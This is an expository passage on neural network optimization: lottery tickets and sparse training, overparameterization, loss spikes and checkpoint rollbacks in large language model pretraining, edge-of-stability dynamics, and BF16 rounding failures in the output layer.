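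Evci and colleagues acknowledge that a path may exist in the sparse network even though their search did not find one. Simple curves of the kind they tried are enough to connect solutions in full networks, so any path in the sparse network must be more complicated. The poor solution behaves like a local minimum in the sparse network, but not once the missing connections are restored. Gradual pruning may work because it keeps those connections early in training, when the network would otherwise get stuck.

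*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) reports that sparse networks also tend to start with weak gradients. This can happen because standard rules set the size of the random starting weights according to how many inputs each unit has before pruning. If pruning then removes 90 percent of the inputs, the typical size of a unit's weighted sum falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Over ten layers without normalization, the signal shrinks by a factor of about 100,000. Scaling the starting weights to the number of remaining inputs avoids this problem. Dynamic sparse training, which moves connections during training, also improves the gradients.

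Evci and colleagues argue that lottery tickets succeed because they relearn the solution they were pruned from, and not because of better gradients, which they do not have. Pruning selects the connections after the full network has trained, so a ticket contains information about where that run ended. It can reach that solution again but is unlikely to find a different one. Tickets are therefore poor evidence that a random network contains many small networks that would each have succeeded alone.

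### Signs and head starts among neurons

Choosing the connections before any training would take less computation. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, found that a sparse network chosen this way can train well if its weights have the right signs, whatever their sizes. But methods that prune before training don't find these signs.

A wrong sign can persist in a network with one unit. Consider the

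 output a · max(0, wx), trained to equal 1 at x = 1. With w = 0.3 and a = 0.6, gradient descent with small steps fits the label. With w = 0.3 and a = −0.6, the output is negative, so gradient descent raises a but lowers w. The difference a² − w² stays constant at 0.27, so w reaches zero when a is still about −0.52. The unit is then dead and the loss stays at ½. With the sizes swapped, so that w = 0.6 and a = −0.3, a crosses zero first and the unit recovers. In a wide network, another unit with the right signs could fit the label instead, but a sparse network has few replacements.

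Gadhikar and colleagues propose Sign-In, a method that expresses the weights in terms of other trainable numbers, which provably makes some weights change sign. Sign-In improves training from scratch but still falls short of methods that start with the full network. The sign changes it causes differ from those that training a full network can produce, so the two approaches complement each other.

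Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, studied why some neurons end up with large weights and others with small ones that pruning can remove. The analysis covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Early in training, each neuron's input weights turn towards a target direction, which depends on the examples that activate the neuron. Let a be the product of the lengths of the neuron's input and output weights, and let δ be its remaining angle to the target. While the loss is still high,

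da/dt = c · cos(δ) · a,

where c is the same for neurons that share a target. A neuron's size therefore grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on its angle. If cos(δ) is 0.9 for one neuron and 0.6 for another, the second grows by a factor of 100 in the time the first takes to grow by a factor of 1,000. Once the leading neurons are large enough to reduce the error, the gradient shrinks for all of them, and the slower ones stay small.

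Pinson tested this with 250 hidden neurons and 200 images from CIFAR-10. When the starting weights were very small, a neuron's angle early in training predicted its final size well. After training, merging neurons that pointed in almost the same direction reduced the network to 150 neurons and raised the loss by 0.1 percent. With starting weights of ordinary size, the angle still helped predict final size, but merging neurons changed the loss noticeably. The derivation also assumes that each neuron responds to a fixed set of examples for a while. It explains why a trained network has removable neurons but does not show that a small network would fail without them.

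### More lucky starts, or fewer traps?

Width could help training in two ways. On the lottery ticket account, a wider network is more likely to contain a small group of neurons whose initial weights happen to train well. On the landscape account, extra neurons remove poor local minima, so initializations that would fail in a narrow network succeed in a wider one.

The lottery account is exactly right for a sum of ReLUs trained on a single example, where one live unit is enough and each added unit halves the chance of failure. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) tested whether it also holds when neurons have to share a task.

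Of 100 four-neuron student networks trained to match a four-neuron teacher, seven succeeded. Each of the seven successful sets of starting weights was then given one additional neuron and trained again with 30 different random draws of that neuron's weights. Only about 65 percent of these larger networks succeeded, although every one contained a group of neurons that had succeeded alone. The added neuron changes the network's output, and therefore the error that all the other neurons learn from. For the whole network to succeed, neurons outside the original group must also end up with weights that do not add to the error.

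A test on a larger network gave less clear results. Martinelli and colleagues took winning tickets from one of Frankle and Carbin's convolutional networks and restored some of the pruned connections. When they chose the new weights to point the ticket's first gradient as far as possible in the wrong direction, test accuracy fell for most levels of pruning. Restored connections with ordinary random weights did no damage and sometimes helped. A ticket therefore doesn't guarantee success in every surrounding network, but typical surrounding weights apparently don't interfere with it in this one.

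The lottery account also predicts how fast the failure rate should fall as networks widen. A network with m neurons contains m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24 groups of four, which is 5 groups for m = 5 and 35 for m = 7. If half of all four-neuron students failed and each group had an independent chance of success, about 3 percent of five-neuron students would fail, and about 3 in 100 billion seven-neuron students. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 students at each width from four to seven, and the failure rate fell far more slowly than this. The groups share neurons, so their chances of success are not independent.

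Counting fewer independent chances gives more accurate predictions. If only groups without shared neurons count as separate chances, the predicted failure rate falls somewhat too slowly. If each neuron has its own independent chance of learning one part of the task, it falls somewhat too fast. The measured rate of decline lies between these predictions. This rules out the popular claim that success grows with the total number of subnetworks, but not every version of the lottery account.

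Splitting a neuron separates the two accounts more directly, because the copies inherit its starting weights and add no new random draw. Martinelli and colleagues took a four-neuron student that had ended at a spurious minimum, went back to its starting weights and split one neuron into two nearly identical copies. The five-neuron network followed almost the same path to the old minimum, which was now a saddle point. There the copies moved apart and the loss fell further, though only to another local minimum. When they repeated the experiment with a three-neuron student, the widened network matched the teacher perfectly, but three neurons could not have matched that teacher, so the extra capacity also helped. These single runs, chosen as illustrations, show that width can help without extra luck, as the proofs about splitting neurons in teacher-student networks suggest, but they don't show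 how often it does.

Other evidence favors the landscape account. When students learned from a teacher with 30 neurons trained on MNIST, their final losses fell into a low and a high cluster. As width grew, more students reached the low cluster, and the losses in the high cluster gradually fell. More chances of a lucky start would explain the first change, but not why the unlucky runs also improved. Restoring the sparse ResNet-50's missing connections opened a way out of its poor solution without a new start. In the convergence proofs for very wide networks, all the units move slightly and together fit the data, so the fit does not depend on a small lucky group.

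Extra width does not remove every place where training can get stuck, and in networks of moderate width the starting weights can still determine whether training succeeds. Martinelli and colleagues suggest that a winning ticket is a set of starting weights that happens to lie in one of the few good regions of a narrow network's loss landscape. Pruning can find such a set because a wide network has already reached a solution, and the weights outside the ticket are small enough to remove after that training.

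## Loss spikes in the training of a 375-billion-parameter model

Where training fell short in the earlier cases, the loss usually stopped falling. In the training of large language models it can also jump upwards in the middle of a run that seemed to be going well. Engineers call such a jump a loss spike, and they often respond by throwing away part of the run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, gives an unusually full record of this for a family of six language models. (The family is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the company Moonshot AI.)

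The largest of the six has 375 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts: most layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team trained it to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 34 million per step. Phase 1 lasted 210,000 steps, and phase 2 continued for another 240,000 on a different mix of data. After a short warm-up in each phase, the learning rate stayed at its peak.

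### Detecting a spike and going back

The loss varies from batch to batch even in a healthy run, so a spike has to stand out from the usual variation. The team measured this with a robust z-score,

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 · MAD),

where m is the median loss over a trailing window of 1 percent of the run, and MAD is the median distance between the losses in that window and their rolling median. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the variation follows a normal distribution. Medians hardly react to a few extreme values, so a spike doesn't hide itself by raising its own baseline. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

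In one mild example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z-score of about 15. A typical fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, and any loss above roughly 0.95 (a z-score of 5) would have counted as a spike. Normally distributed noise would exceed that threshold only about once in 3.5 million steps.

The team used this score to count spikes afterwards. During the run, a simpler program checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. If ten consecutive losses were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, the program relaunched the run from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) made before the losses rose. The single-step spike to 1.07 would not have triggered a relaunch.

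The run saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint, so it loses at most about 250 steps. A rollback resumes from an earlier one and loses more. Either way, the run's history then includes branches that the team abandoned as well as the path that led to the final model.

### The record of the largest model

In phase 1, the team counted 83 spike episodes on the kept path and 184 on discarded branches. In phase 2, it counted 71 on the kept path and 38 on discarded branches. The team rolled the model back 40 times, 29 of them in phase 1. Of these 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike. The largest rollback undid 4,217 steps.

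Most spikes on the training path that the team kept were short. In phase 1, half of them lasted four steps or fewer, although the median peak z-score was about 17 and the largest was about 950. A much worse spike began at step 84,114, on a branch that the team later discarded. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still above its old level when the branch ended, 433 steps after the spike began. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same steps without trouble.

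The count of 184 includes repeats, because a spike counts again each time the run replays the same steps and fails. The longest series of failures came near the end of phase 1. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. At that point, the model's predictions were worse than giving all 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a loss of 12.4.

The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Of ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the point where earlier attempts had spiked. Four later resumes from step 199,500 also passed it. The saved state from the first path was apparently already close to failure before any sign of it appeared in the loss.

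More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past the spike near step 200,520 only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitoring program can retry the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who decides how far to go back.

### Who produced the loss curve

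The procedure that trained this model could undo earlier steps, which gradient descent alone cannot do. A monitor and engineers compared the loss with what they expected, and when a stretch of training went wrong, they discarded it and went back, much as a search program backtracks from a dead end. The smooth loss curve of the finished run shows only the segments they kept. The convergence proofs for wide networks use steps small enough to keep the loss falling, whereas this run used a learning rate at which some continuations failed, and going back made that rate workable.

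The team also discarded the optimizer's running averages and warmed up the learning rate again between phases. At the end of phase 2, it averaged the weights of four checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart and started the next stage of training from that average, a point gradient descent had not reached.

The optimizer still produced the decrease in loss, since every step on the kept path was an ordinary update and the monitor could only accept or reject the results. But the run is evidence about gradient descent with a monitor intervening. Nobody knows where training would have ended without the monitor, because the team stopped the branches that might have shown it.

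### Little warning from the gradient

An early warning of spikes would save much of this work, and the gradient norm is an obvious candidate. The team estimated how the odds of a spike depend on the norm in the preceding steps, adjusting for recent spikes and restarts. When the logarithm of the norm was one standard deviation higher in the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps before the spike added no measurable predictive information.

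This rise is a weak predictor of spikes. A spike began about once in 2,500 steps on the kept path of phase 1, so one is still very unlikely at any given step even when the odds nearly double. The team also points out that a rise so close to the spike may already be part of it. Spikes occurred even though the run shortened any gradient longer than 1, a common precaution called clipping, which affected about 1.5 percent of steps in phase 1 and 0.5 percent in phase 2.

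### The smaller models and the predecessor

Four of the five smaller models trained stably by the team's standard, with at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps.

| Model | Steps | Spikes on the kept path | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
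| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

Size alone does not explain these differences, since the model with 7 billion parameters was far less stable than those with 32 and 36 billion. The data do not explain them either, since the 7-billion and 32-billion models were trained on identical batches at every step, yet the first had 509 spikes and the second 105. Comparing spike counts between models is rough, because the score measures each jump against the model's own usual variation. The 3.7-billion model had 226 spikes and a single rollback, so the team evidently did not consider most of its spikes serious.

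According to *K2-V2* (2025), the vast majority of spikes in the team's previous model, which has 70 billion parameters, fell in the first 40 percent of training. In the newer family, that share was between 43 and 67 percent for every run with a constant learning rate, while an even spread would give 40 percent. The team suspects that the difference comes from the learning rate, which fell gradually in the older run. The smallest new model fits this explanation, because its learning rate also fell and 91 percent of its spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. But its data and vocabulary also differed from those of the other new models, which could also have affected the timing.

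After phase 2, the largest model trained for another 57,000 steps on more carefully chosen data while its learning rate fell to a tenth of the peak. The kept path of this stage had only twelve spikes, ten of them barely over the threshold. Training was still rolled back three times, about as often per step as in phase 2, but never by more than 1,249 steps.

### Other large runs

Engineers were already rescuing training runs by hand in the case of PaLM and OPT, large language models that Google and Meta presented in 2022. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual measures from that period as returning to an earlier checkpoint, skipping the data near the spike and changing the learning rate. The PaLM team found that the data near a spike caused no spike when training reached them from a different checkpoint, which agrees with what happened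 after the rollback to step 196,000. In much smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that set off a spike only postponed the next one.

Developers have reported almost no loss spikes in some recent runs. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters whose completed training run, on 17 trillion tokens, had no spikes. They had designed the attention layers for stability by normalizing the queries and keys and gating the output. Their first runs were still unstable, and one of their remedies was to use a gentler rule to balance the load among experts.

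*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), by the company StepFun, reports a single loss spike while training a 196-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. Early experiments had suffered sharp spikes from which the runs did not recover. The team credits the improvement to detailed monitoring, which led it to use a more precise number format in one part of the optimizer. In the last layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew explosively while the training loss hardly changed, so a smooth loss curve does not rule out instability inside the model.

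Training DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, was more difficult. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability, and rollbacks alone did not stop the spikes from returning. The team therefore built a system that responds to each spike automatically. It goes back a short way in training and uses slightly older weights to choose experts for a while, then returns to normal training. The team also limited the size of certain activations throughout training. The automatic response is now part of the training algorithm. The team says it does not fully understand why these measures work.

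These reports do not show which measure matters most, because each team changed several things at once and none repeated a full-size run without those changes.

### What spikes cost

The most direct effect of the loss spikes was wasted computation. The deepest rollback of the 375-billion-parameter model discarded the training on about 141 billion tokens. Each of the 40 rollbacks discarded more than 250 steps, for a total of more than 10,000 steps, or about 2 percent of the length of the run. The many restarts wasted additional computation.

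Late failures waste the most compute. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models whose losses were nearly the same for most of the run. After using most of its planned compute, the model with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered.

It is harder to establish whether a spike also harms the final model, since that would require a comparison with the same run without the spike. Pei, Zhou and colleagues reported some reassuring evidence in *BioMatrix* (June 2026), for which they further trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 304 billion tokens of text and biological data. The loss spiked several times during training and recovered within a few steps each time without intervention. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had about the same loss on held-out data, and later checkpoints kept improving.

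That is good evidence that brief spikes can be harmless, at least in small models that had already been trained. It is weaker evidence about wide spikes. The K2 Team left narrow spikes alone in its 70-billion-parameter run but rolled back wide ones, because it had seen them sometimes hurt performance on later tasks. With such rollbacks, the spikes that remain in a finished model's training history are mostly mild, so the model's good condition is little evidence of what the discarded spikes would have done.

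Some spikes do lasting damage. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss did not recover by itself, so an uncorrected run would continue but fail to converge. Substantially lowering the learning rate prevented the spikes, but training was then slower and ended at a higher loss. A team may therefore reasonably accept a few spikes in exchange for larger steps.

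Other remedies do not seem to require this trade-off. Midway through training InfiX-V1, another mixture of experts, its developers limited certain activations after obvious spikes had appeared. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that the loss rose briefly, then dropped rapidly and eventually fell below that of the run without the limit. The instability had probably been keeping the loss higher than necessary, although the limit may also have helped in other ways.

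## Why the loss jumps or diverges

The K2 Team could undo a loss spike by going back to an earlier checkpoint, but this did not reveal the cause. The best understood cause is overshooting. A gradient step follows the slope at the current weights, and if the slope changes quickly, the step can go too far and raise the loss. This can happen even with good data and a small model.

### The stability limit

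Take a loss with one weight and constant curvature a, ½a(w − w\*)², whose minimum is at w\*. Its gradient is a(w − w\*), so a step with learning rate η changes the distance to the minimum by a fixed factor:

w − w\* ← (1 − ηa)(w − w\*).

If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. If ηa is above 2, the factor 1 − ηa is below −1, so each step overshoots and ends further away. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if the curvature a is below 2/η.

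A quadratic loss with many weights splits into independent directions, and the largest curvature among them, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in the steep direction by −0.8, and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2 and gradient descent diverges, although in the other direction alone it would converge at any learning rate below 2.

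### Thrown into a flatter part of the valley

On a quadratic, an unstable run keeps diverging. The curvature of a neural network's loss varies from place to place, so an unstable run may end up somewhere flatter. For example, the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a valley of global minima where w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (1, 1) but about 16 at (4, 0.25). With η = 0.2, gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 10, so it is stable near the first point and unstable near the second, where each step multiplies a small error by about −2.2.

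The error is e = w₁w₂ − 1. One step changes w₁ to w₁ − ηe·w₂ and w₂ to w₂ − ηe·w₁. The table shows a run that starts at (4, 0.26), just off the valley floor.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Error e | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.004 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 3.99 | 0.14 | −0.43 | 0.094 | 15.9 |
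| 4 | 4.00 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 3.91 | −0.27 | −2.07 | 2.1 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 3.80 | 1.35 | 4.11 | 8.4 | 16.2 |
| 7 | 2.69 | −1.77 | −5.77 | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 1.33 | −0.14 | 0.010 | 2.2 |

The loss rises about 20,000-fold and then falls sharply. Starting at step 8, the run converges to a global minimum near (0.73, 1.38), where the curvature is only 2.4.

Each step multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − (ηe)². The curvature on the valley floor is √((w₁² − w₂²)² + 4), so the run moves to a flatter place as the difference shrinks. A step with an error of 0.04 shrinks the difference by less than 0.01%, while a step with an error of 4.11 shrinks it by two thirds.

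But a step increases the difference when the error is so large that |ηe| exceeds √2. With η = 0.3 and the same starting point, ηe reaches 2.3 at the fifth step, and the weights then grow without limit.

When the loss jumps and then recovers, researchers call it a catapult. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) works through the same loss function with η = 0.95 and a starting point much closer to the limit, and the loss rises only tenfold before the run settles. Farid considers it an open problem whether the spikes in large pretraining runs are catapults.

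### The edge of stability

Unlike the valley example, which starts in a place that is too steep, real networks usually start in a flat place and move to steeper ones as they train. Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks with the exact gradient of the full training set, the sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η. They call this progressive sharpening and do not know why it happens. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, trained with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228.

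With an ordinary learning rate, the sharpness reaches the limit during training. In one run, a network with two hidden layers was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, for which the limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the oscillations grew as they would on a quadratic. At first they were too small to affect the loss. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, then began falling again, with many small rises along the way. The sharpness stayed at or just above the limit for the rest of training, a regime called the edge of stability.

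Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. During a run at the edge of stability, they cut η from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit of 300. This is stronger evidence than the match between the sharpness and 2/η alone.

Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the sharpness hovers there. In Farid's summary, their simplified model has two variables, the displacement q along the steepest direction and the sharpness λ:

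q ← (1 − ηλ)q

λ ← λ + η(α − g²q²)

Here α is the rate of progressive sharpening and g measures how strongly the sharpness depends on the weights. While the sharpness λ is above 2/η, the oscillation q grows. Once g²q² exceeds α, the sharpness starts to fall. When it drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness can rise again.

The two-weight valley has the second effect but no progressive sharpening, so the run above ended with a curvature of 2.4, well below the limit of 10. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that the curvature often ends well below the limit in simple models but just below it in real networks. They constructed a simple function for which it also ends just below the limit and proved why.

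Transformers can also train at the edge. Farid trained a one-block transformer on the full training set with 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, from three random seeds. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times the limit of 2/η. In the 26 runs examined more closely, two to six directions had curvatures above the limit at every step, but the average curvature along the steps taken was within 0.2 percent of the limit. A sharpness slightly above 2/η therefore does not mean that a run is about to fail. Divergence was irregular across learning rates. With one seed, training diverged at a learning rate of 1.68 but not at 2.47.

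These results are for full-batch training. With SGD the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, though Cohen and colleagues note that the learning rate and batch size still strongly influence it.

### What this does to proofs that assume small steps

The convergence proofs for wide networks are still correct, and the edge of stability matters less for the networks they describe because the curvature of a very wide lazy network hardly changes. But the proofs do not cover ordinary training. For the VGG network above, η would have to stay below 2/2,228, or about 0.0009, and Cohen and colleagues call learning rates this small completely unreasonable for standard networks on CIFAR-10. In a smaller example with cross-entropy, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate that never reached the limit and 1,000 steps at a larger one that did.

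Proofs for larger steps have begun to appear. MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, obtained rates of convergence for cases in which the loss may never settle into a steady decline. Let λ\* be the sharpness at the flattest global minimum. Their theorem distinguishes three regimes for a run that starts close to the valley:

- Subcritical, η < 2/λ\*. A run that starts where the valley is slightly too steep oscillates for a limited time while it drifts to flatter ground. Once it is below the limit, it converges exponentially fast to a global minimum, though not to the flattest one.
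- Critical, η = 2/λ\*. The oscillation never stops but shrinks like 1/√t after t steps, and the run converges slowly to the flattest global minimum.
- Supercritical, η slightly above 2/λ\*. The run approaches the flattest minimum but ends up jumping back and forth across it forever.

The two-weight valley satisfies their assumptions. Its flattest minimum is (1, 1) with λ\* = 2, so the critical learning rate is 1. The run with η = 0.2 behaved like the subcritical case, although it started much further above the limit than the theorem allows. At η = 1.05, the weights end up alternating between about (1.09, 1.09) and (0.87, 0.87), and the loss between 0.018 and 0.028. Gradient descent then stays near the global minima but cannot converge to one until the learning rate is lowered.

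The theorem covers only problems with a single number to fit, such as one output on one example, which MacDonald and colleagues call a severe limitation. A theorem in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) allows many outputs and examples. Gan proves convergence to a global minimum when η equals exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at a nearby minimum, where the classical argument stops working. The proof requires a single steepest direction and a condition on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss that keeps the oscillations bounded. According to Gan, experiments suggest that practical networks meet this condition, but no theory explains why. Both theorems assume that training starts close to a set of global minima, so they do not explain how it gets there from random weights.

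### Adam's delayed estimate of gradient size

Large language models usually train with Adam or a close variant, which has its own stability limit. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, 2022) reports that in full-batch training with common settings, the sharpness settles at 38/η when measured after Adam's rescaling of each weight.

The rescaling can itself cause instability. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step of η·m/√v. The setting β₂ determines how many recent steps v mostly reflects, about 20 at β₂ = 0.95 and about 1,000 at β₂ = 0.999. Suppose the gradient for some weight has been 1 for a long time, then jumps to 10 and stays there. With the usual setting for m, m catches up within a few dozen steps. If β₂ = 0.999, v rises more slowly than m, and the steps grow to 5.2 times their normal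 size, compared with a peak of 1.1 times if β₂ = 0.95.

Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and changed nothing else. The loss was smooth at 0.95 but spiked at 0.999. A second run at 0.999 saw the same data in the same order but started from different weights, and it spiked at different steps, so no single batch caused the spikes.

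The experiment shows that β₂ can cause spikes, but it doesn't show that the lag in v is the reason. Tian and Paquette favor an explanation based on gradient noise. They found spikes even in a model with a quadratic loss, where gradient descent on the full data would either converge or diverge. Random batches make the weights wander around the minimum. If the curvatures in different directions are of similar size, the effects average out and the loss stays smooth. But if a few curvatures are far larger than the rest, as happens when the inputs follow a steep power law, the loss surges whenever the weights wander along one of those directions.

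They used this idea to simulate individual layers of the language model from a checkpoint. The simulations had bumps for the two runs with β₂ = 0.999 and were smoother for the other run. This supports their account, but the simulated bumps were smaller than the real spikes. They think interactions between layers or higher derivatives of the loss may also matter.

### Growing attention scores

An attention head computes matching scores from query and key vectors and turns them into weights with the softmax function. Two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If training multiplies both scores by 20, the second weight drops to about two in a billion, and almost no gradient passes back through the softmax to correct the scores.

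According to Farid, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced instability from growing attention scores in small models at high learning rates. The usual remedy is to normalize the queries and keys, which bounds the scores. Arcee Trinity's training run used this remedy and had no spikes, but it also included several other changes, so it is weak evidence about this cause. Chen and colleagues normalized the queries and keys in all their experiments to exclude attention scores as a cause and study only the scores at the model's output.

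### Output scores that drift

The last layer of a language model, called the head, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token i is zᵢ = eᵢ·h, where eᵢ is the token's vector and h is the network's internal state, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The 404-million-parameter run that got steadily worse after using most of its compute failed in this layer. Chen and colleagues call such failures time bombs. They trained models of this size on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered optimal, and found that the scores grew faster and faster before the failure.

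Earlier work traced this growth to Adam. The gradient of the cross-entropy for the vector eᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The probabilities pᵢ and the yᵢ each add up to 1, so the gradients for the whole vocabulary add up to zero, and plain SGD doesn't change the average token vector. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so the results generally don't add up to zero. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first is correct, and h is 1, then the gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Rare tokens usually have small gradients, so suppose the typical sizes are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Adam then turns the gradients into −0.5, 0.6 and 1, which add up to 1.1. Over many steps the average token vector drifts, and so does the average score.

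In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, this drift would not affect training, however long it continued. If every token vector shifts by the same vector μ, every score changes by the same number, μ·h. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the probabilities and the head's gradients stay the same. The gradient passed back to earlier layers, the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)eᵢ, also stays the same, because the shift adds μ times the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ), which is zero. Weight decay would make a difference because it acts on the shifted vectors.

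### How rounding makes the drift harmful

Large models usually compute the scores in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds them to eight significant binary digits. Neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give the example of two tokens with scores 0 and 1, which have probabilities 0.27 and 0.73. If both scores drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 rounds both to −1,024, so both probabilities become 0.5. Standard software subtracts the largest score before it applies the softmax, but this doesn't restore the difference because the scores have already been rounded.

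Chen and colleagues tested this by changing only the precision of the head. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, using three versions of the head. FP32 uses 32 bits throughout. BF16 mixed, the usual choice for large models, stores the weights in 32 bits but computes in 16. BF16 true also stores the head's weights and Adam's running averages in 16 bits. The table shows how many runs ended in a time bomb at each peak learning rate. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

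| Precision of the head | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 true | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The scores also grew in the FP32 runs, but training remained stable, so growth alone was not enough to cause the failure in this setting. To measure the rounding error directly, they recomputed the scores in 32 bits from the same internal states and compared the two versions. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. This growth alone would only be a correlation, but together with the effect of changing the precision, it is strong evidence that rounding was a cause.

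Chen and colleagues report that BF16 rounding in a widely used method for computing attention breaks the same zero-sum property of the gradients and can also cause instability late in training.

### Which remedies worked

Computing the head in FP32 is the most direct remedy, but it is slow and doubles the memory for what is often the largest array in training. Three cheaper remedies keep the scores small enough for BF16:

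- The z-loss adds a penalty of 0.0001 · (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of exp(zᵢ) over the vocabulary. In the example with scores near −1,025, the penalty would be about 105, so training would never let the scores drift that far.
- Centering subtracts the average token vector from all token vectors after every step.
- SGD with momentum replaces Adam in the head only. Its updates keep the sum at zero, so the drift does not arise.

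All five unprotected runs failed with BF16 mixed precision and a learning rate of 0.1. Each remedy prevented the failure in all five seeds and kept the rounding error low. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remedies all work partly by controlling rounding error. This evidence is less direct than the precision test, because the remedies also change the size of the scores and affect training in other ways.

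The remedies differ under more extreme conditions. In the long runs with 404 million parameters, versions of Adam with centering or z-loss still failed at the highest learning rate, 0.3, while SGD in the head remained stable. But SGD needed a momentum of 0.99 instead of the usual 0.9. When the head's weights were also in 16 bits, SGD learned more slowly than the other remedies and ended at a noticeably higher loss. A corrected softmax, which removes rounding errors from the gradient but not from the scores, only delayed the failures with BF16 true.

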